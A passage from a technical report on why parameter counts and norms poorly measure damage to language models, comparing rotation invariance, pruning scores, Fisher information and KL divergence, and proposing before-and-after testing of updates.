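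The signs of the changes also matter. If each of the 4,096 changes had the same sign as its input, the output would shift by 4.1, or 64 times as far, even though the number of changes and their norm would be the same. Gradient training can align the signs in this way.

An error in a weight shifts the output in proportion to the activation the weight multiplies, and real activations differ enough for this to matter. In OPT-125M, Liu and Chen traced collapses caused by one-bit changes to an input channel that reached about 6, while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error therefore shifts the output about 30 times as far on that channel as on a channel at 0.2.

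A large shift in one block's output does not always damage the model. Doubling a super weight changes the output as much as deleting it, but only deletion causes collapse, because later normalization offsets the growth of an activation spike but cannot restore a missing one.

### Rotating the residual stream

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can rotate the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm without changing what the model computes. The first step is to multiply the gains into the matrices that follow them, so that norm(h) only rescales h to a standard length. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies QᵀQ = I and never changes a vector's length. The rotated model differs from the original in three ways:

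- Every embedding vector e becomes Qe.
- Every matrix A that reads the stream, including the unembedding, becomes AQᵀ.
- Every matrix B that writes to the stream becomes QB.

Suppose that the stream before some block is Qh where the original model has h, as it is at the start. Since Q preserves length, norm(Qh) = Q norm(h). The block's first matrix then gives

AQᵀ · Q norm(h) = A norm(h),

so all the intermediate values inside the block are the same as before. If the original block adds Bz to the stream, the new one adds QBz, and the stream becomes Q(h + Bz). The same relation therefore holds before the next block, and the unembedding finally cancels the rotation. In exact arithmetic, the two models make identical predictions.

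Adding ε to the entry in row k and column i of a down-projection is equivalent to adding ε times column k of Q to column i in the rotated model. With 4,096 channels, every entry of Q can be 1/64 or −1/64. The one-weight change then becomes 4,096 changes of size ε/64, with exactly the same effect. Deleting the super weight of Llama 2 7B is therefore equivalent to editing 4,096 weights in a rotated version of the model. The edit's Euclidean norm is the same in both versions, so the norm at least does not depend on the choice of Q.

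Liu and Chen's defence against bit flips, which rotates the inputs of individual matrices, shows the same effect in practice. After rotation, it took thousands of bit changes to reproduce three collapses that had each needed only one. Ashkboos and colleagues used their rotation for compression, turning the stream so that some channels carried very little and then deleting those channels. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

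LayerNorm needs an extra step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all channels are equal, which an arbitrary rotation does not preserve. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to models that normalize a block's output, such as Gemma 2, because the normalization's gains act on individual channels just before the output is added to the stream, and no later matrix can absorb them.

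### Changing millions of weights without effect

The reverse case is simpler. Add the same vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix. For a final hidden state h, the logit of token i becomes

(r_i + c) · h = r_i · h + c · h.

Every logit rises by the same amount s = c · h. The softmax multiplies its numerator and its denominator by e^s, and the factor cancels. In Llama 2 7B, this changes 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million weights, and no prediction. The vector c can be as long as one likes, so a large norm doesn't prove damage any more than a large count does. (In a model with tied matrices, the same edit would also change the input embeddings.)

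The number of parameters does not even limit how much they can store. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, constructed a smooth function with a single parameter α that reproduces any finite list of numbers between 0 and 1:

f(k) = sin²(2^(kτ) · arcsin √α).

Here k is the position in the list, counted from zero, and τ is the number of binary digits of accuracy. A simpler version of the construction stores 0.75 and 0.25, which are 0.11 and 0.01 in binary, by joining their digits into α = 0.1101, or 0.8125 in decimal. The first two binary digits of α give 0.75. Multiplying α by 4 and dropping the whole part gives 0.25.

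The parameter α must contain as many bits as the data it encodes. Encoding a list of 1,000 eight-bit numbers requires an α with about 2,400 decimal digits, and the function is useless for predicting numbers outside the list. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so the construction is weak evidence of what a single weight in a real network could learn. It does show that capacity depends on the number of bits and on how the rest of the function uses them. The number of trained parameters is no more reliable as a guide to damage, since training 13 numbers can change most of a model's weights.

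### Predicting the change in loss

A more principled estimate starts from the loss. If all the weights together change by a vector Δ, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight alone, and its off-diagonal entries, or cross terms, describe how pairs of weights interact.

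Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used this formula to choose which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. The network had 2,578 parameters, which controlled about 100,000 connections because many connections shared a value. Its Hessian had some 6.5 million entries, so they simplified. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and they ignored the cross terms and everything beyond second order. Deleting a weight u with curvature h then costs

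s = h u² / 2.

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 raises the error by an estimated 2, while deleting a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 raises it by an estimated 0.5. Deleting the weights with the lowest estimates raised the error far less than deleting the smallest weights. The summed estimates also predicted the actual error well until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone. After that, the error grew faster than predicted, which Le Cun and colleagues attributed to the terms that the estimate leaves out.

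In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in the Hessian for every problem they examined. In one test, a network with nine weights had learned to decide whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Pruning by magnitude or by the diagonal score removed a weight whose loss further training could not repair. Using the full Hessian, they removed a different weight and adjusted the remaining eight, which returned the error to zero.

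The output shift shows how inaccurate a damage estimate based only on the diagonal curvature terms can be in a language model. Each output weight's own curvature is never negative, so summing the separate contributions of 131 million weights predicts a rise in loss, but the cross terms cancel that rise completely.

Including the cross terms is still not enough when weights can replace one another. Take the loss

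L = (1 − a)² (1 − b)²

at a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the loss at 0, but setting both to zero raises it to 1. The gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero at the starting point, so even the full second-order formula predicts no damage. The four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B behaved much like this, since the model collapsed only when all of them were masked.

Normalization causes a similar failure for a single large deletion. When a spike of 2,000 shrinks the ordinary channels from 1 to 0.03, the slope and curvature predict that removing the spike would raise them to about 0.1, but they return to 1. The estimate is wrong because it is made at the model's current weights, where the spike's size hardly matters, and deleting the spike moves the model far outside that region.

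### Scores built from weights, inputs and gradients

The spectral norm of an update is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. It distinguishes concentrated changes from scattered ones. A change of 1 to a single entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of 1, while random changes to all its entries with the same overall Euclidean norm have a spectral norm of about 0.03. But the spectral norm does not show whether any real input points in the direction the update stretches most.

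The norm also has to be that of the update, not of the matrix before and after training. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training methods that only multiply a matrix by orthogonal matrices never change its singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Comparing the singular values before and after training would therefore show no change, however different the outputs had become.

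Multiplying the update Δ by actual inputs solves part of this problem. If the columns of X are the inputs from a sample of text, the size of ΔX is the total change in the layer's output. When the update deletes one weight, this size equals that weight's Wanda score. Sun and colleagues, who proposed Wanda, point out that it applies the idea of *Optimal Brain Damage* to the layer's output instead of the final loss. The score gives the exact size of the change in the layer's output from a single deletion, because that output is a linear function of the weights, but it doesn't account for what later layers do.

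Fisher information connects weights to the model's predictions. For weight θ_i, it is the average of (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)², where p is the probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. The full matrix F also includes the products for pairs of weights, and for small changes

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The full matrix correctly gives zero for the output shift, but it is far too large to compute for a language model. Researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which gives a nonzero value for the same shift.

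A newer score uses the gradient term alone. Deleting θ_i changes it by −θ_i, so the predicted change in loss is −θ_i g_i. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) prove in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that this score measures how strongly the loss responds to a relative change in the weight, such as 1%. The score is therefore consistent under rescaling, in that the score of a normalization gain is the sum of the scores of all the weights it scales.

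Datta and colleagues set the highest-scoring weights to zero in three models and tested them on programming, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Zeroing about 1,500 weights in Llama 3.2 3B, or 0.5 parts per million, reduced its scores to nearly zero on most tests. With 8,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly when given a school mathematics problem. It still solved the problem when the 8,000 weights were chosen by size alone or by gradient alone.

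Deleting the weights with the most negative scores also caused collapse, although the formula predicts that it should lower the loss. The score is therefore good for finding sensitive weights but unreliable for predicting the effect of deleting them. The main comparison did not include scores based on activations, so it does not show whether gradient-based scores are better for finding critical weights.

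Running both models on held-out text and measuring the KL divergence between their predictions avoids all these approximations. The table compares the measures on the cases above.

| Measure | Same after rotation | Zero for the output shift | Accurate for large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed-entry count | No | No | No |
| Euclidean or spectral norm of the update | Yes | No | No |
| Change times activation | Yes | No | Within one layer |
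| Diagonal Fisher information | No | No | No |
| Full Fisher information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weight-adjusted gradients | No | Yes, if summed | No |
| KL divergence | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the text tested |

### What a KL divergence guarantees

Suppose that a task gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. On any prompt, the expected score can change by at most

√(KL / 2),

where KL is the divergence for whole answers. *TMS* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove a limit twice as large.

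The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of its per-token divergences, averaged over the answers the reference model would write. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.0001, the total is 0.02 and the score can change by at most 10 percentage points. If each contributes 0.01, the total is 2 and the limit is 100 points, which allows any change in score. A per-token divergence that looks small can therefore accompany complete failure in long answers, like the collapse of DeepSeek-R1 after the loss of ten experts.

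A small divergence rules out a large loss of performance, but a model may diverge a lot and still give correct answers in different words.

### How well the measures predict forgetting

The most direct comparison of these measures comes from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network to recognize handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, using either supervised or reinforcement learning, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve relating it to forgetting and calculated how much of the variation in forgetting the curve explained.

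| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as defined in this report | 96% |
| KL divergence with the two models exchanged | 93% |
| Fisher-weighted norm of the update | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the update | 58% |
| Euclidean change in activations | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The table doesn't include the number of changed parameters. Earlier work reported that reinforcement learning changes few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. The BF16 number format keeps so few digits that a change of less than about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight can be rounded away. Training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance but changed weights throughout the network. The number of changed parameters can therefore depend on the number format as well as the coordinates.

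Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would minimize the divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence itself contributes to forgetting. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They give no comparable figures for the weight-based measures in language models, so the large gap in the table comes from one small image network.

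They measured the divergence on the new task, not on unrelated text, and later results with this shortcut are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared six ways of training two models on new documents. For news articles, divergence on the training text correlated positively with forgetting, at between 0.22 and 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, with a low of −0.55. Six points per correlation are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results don't support a general law linking this divergence to forgetting.

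*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely reason. The mathematical limit applies to divergence on the old task's text, so measuring divergence on the new task helps only if the two tasks' text is similar.

Divergence may not predict forgetting even when it is measured on the right text. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after supervised training on science questions with a version that then went through reinforcement learning. The second version forgot less despite diverging more from the original. It kept 68% of the attention heads that the original relied on for science questions, compared with 52% after supervised training alone. This result covers one model and one task, and it is compatible with the inequality, which doesn't imply that a large divergence is harmful.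 Model size may also matter. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew, but larger models lost less.

Weight-based measures have some predictive value in language models. In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a series of tasks. The norm of an update had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting. The correlation was 0.59 for a measure of how far the update's main directions differed from those of the changes already in the model. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026), update size, divergence and forgetting all rose with adapter rank, so that experiment cannot separate them. The pattern did not carry over directly to training on mathematics.

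Almost all this evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where the new task is a natural place to look for change. Flipping a bit involves no new task, and a fact edit is meant to change the model's answer about that fact. So for changes to a few parameters, the divergence that matters is on text the change did not target.

### When the count is informative

The count becomes useful when the changes are random, similar in size and confined to one type of layer. Suppose that n randomly chosen weights change by independent amounts with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The gradient term and the cross terms then average out, which leaves

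average ΔL ≈ ½ n σ² h̄,

where h̄ is the average curvature of the weights in that layer type. As long as the changes are small, doubling n doubles the expected damage. Random masking of neurons follows this pattern roughly, with a gradual rise in perplexity up to 1,000 neurons. The count also works for deletions that one method selects by the same rule, which is why pruning studies can sensibly compare 30% with 50%.

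An average can still hide rare disasters, like the few collapses among the random-error trials on OPT-125M.

When damage depends on whether a change includes one critical weight, the number of weights changed at random determines the chance of including it. Deleting 1,000 random weights from Llama 2 7B has about a one in 6.7 million chance of including its super weight, while deleting a random 30% has a 30% chance.

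### A test before and after an update

A practical test compares the changed model with a saved copy of the original on text chosen before the update. Most of this text should be unrelated to the change and include ordinary prose, code, conversations and several languages. The test should also include answers written by the original model, since the limit on lost performance depends on those answers. Each input needs the same format as in normal use, including any start-of-text token, because whether an edit causes collapse can depend on that token.

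For every passage, one records the loss of the original and changed models and the KL divergence between their predictions. The worst passages matter as much as the average. As a control, rounding the original model to slightly lower precision shows how much divergence a harmless change produces. A second control, making random changes of the same size in the same matrices, shows whether the position of the real change matters.

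Testing a network on unrelated text may not reveal the loss of a particular skill. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of learning a series of tasks. One method stored new information in a memory tied to short sequences of tokens, while another merged its updates into the weights. On general text, the memory method's internal representations drifted by 6.1%, compared with 30.3% for the merging method. But the memory method's loss on previously learned tasks rose more, by 0.69 compared with 0.46. A test for damage therefore needs to directly measure the abilities users rely on.

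Abilities a model gains in the last stages of its training are likely to be damaged. In the study of new documents, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news articles lowered its score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9% to 24.5% and its score on following instructions from 80.7% to 65.8%. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test, fell only from 53.7% to 52.3%. Across four models, the tasks that had gained most from the developers' later training tended to lose most. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) also found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of knowledge don't measure.

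Both models should write some long answers without help, so that their own mistakes can accumulate. Endless repetition and answers that run to the length limit are easy to count automatically. If a failure affects 1% of prompts, testing about 300 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Every update needs its own test, because a sample of edits can easily miss collapses as rare as those caused by ROME. When an update fails, undoing its parts one at a time may not reveal the cause. Either of two parts can be enough to cause the damage, or the two can cause it only in combination, so the search has to include groups of parts as well.
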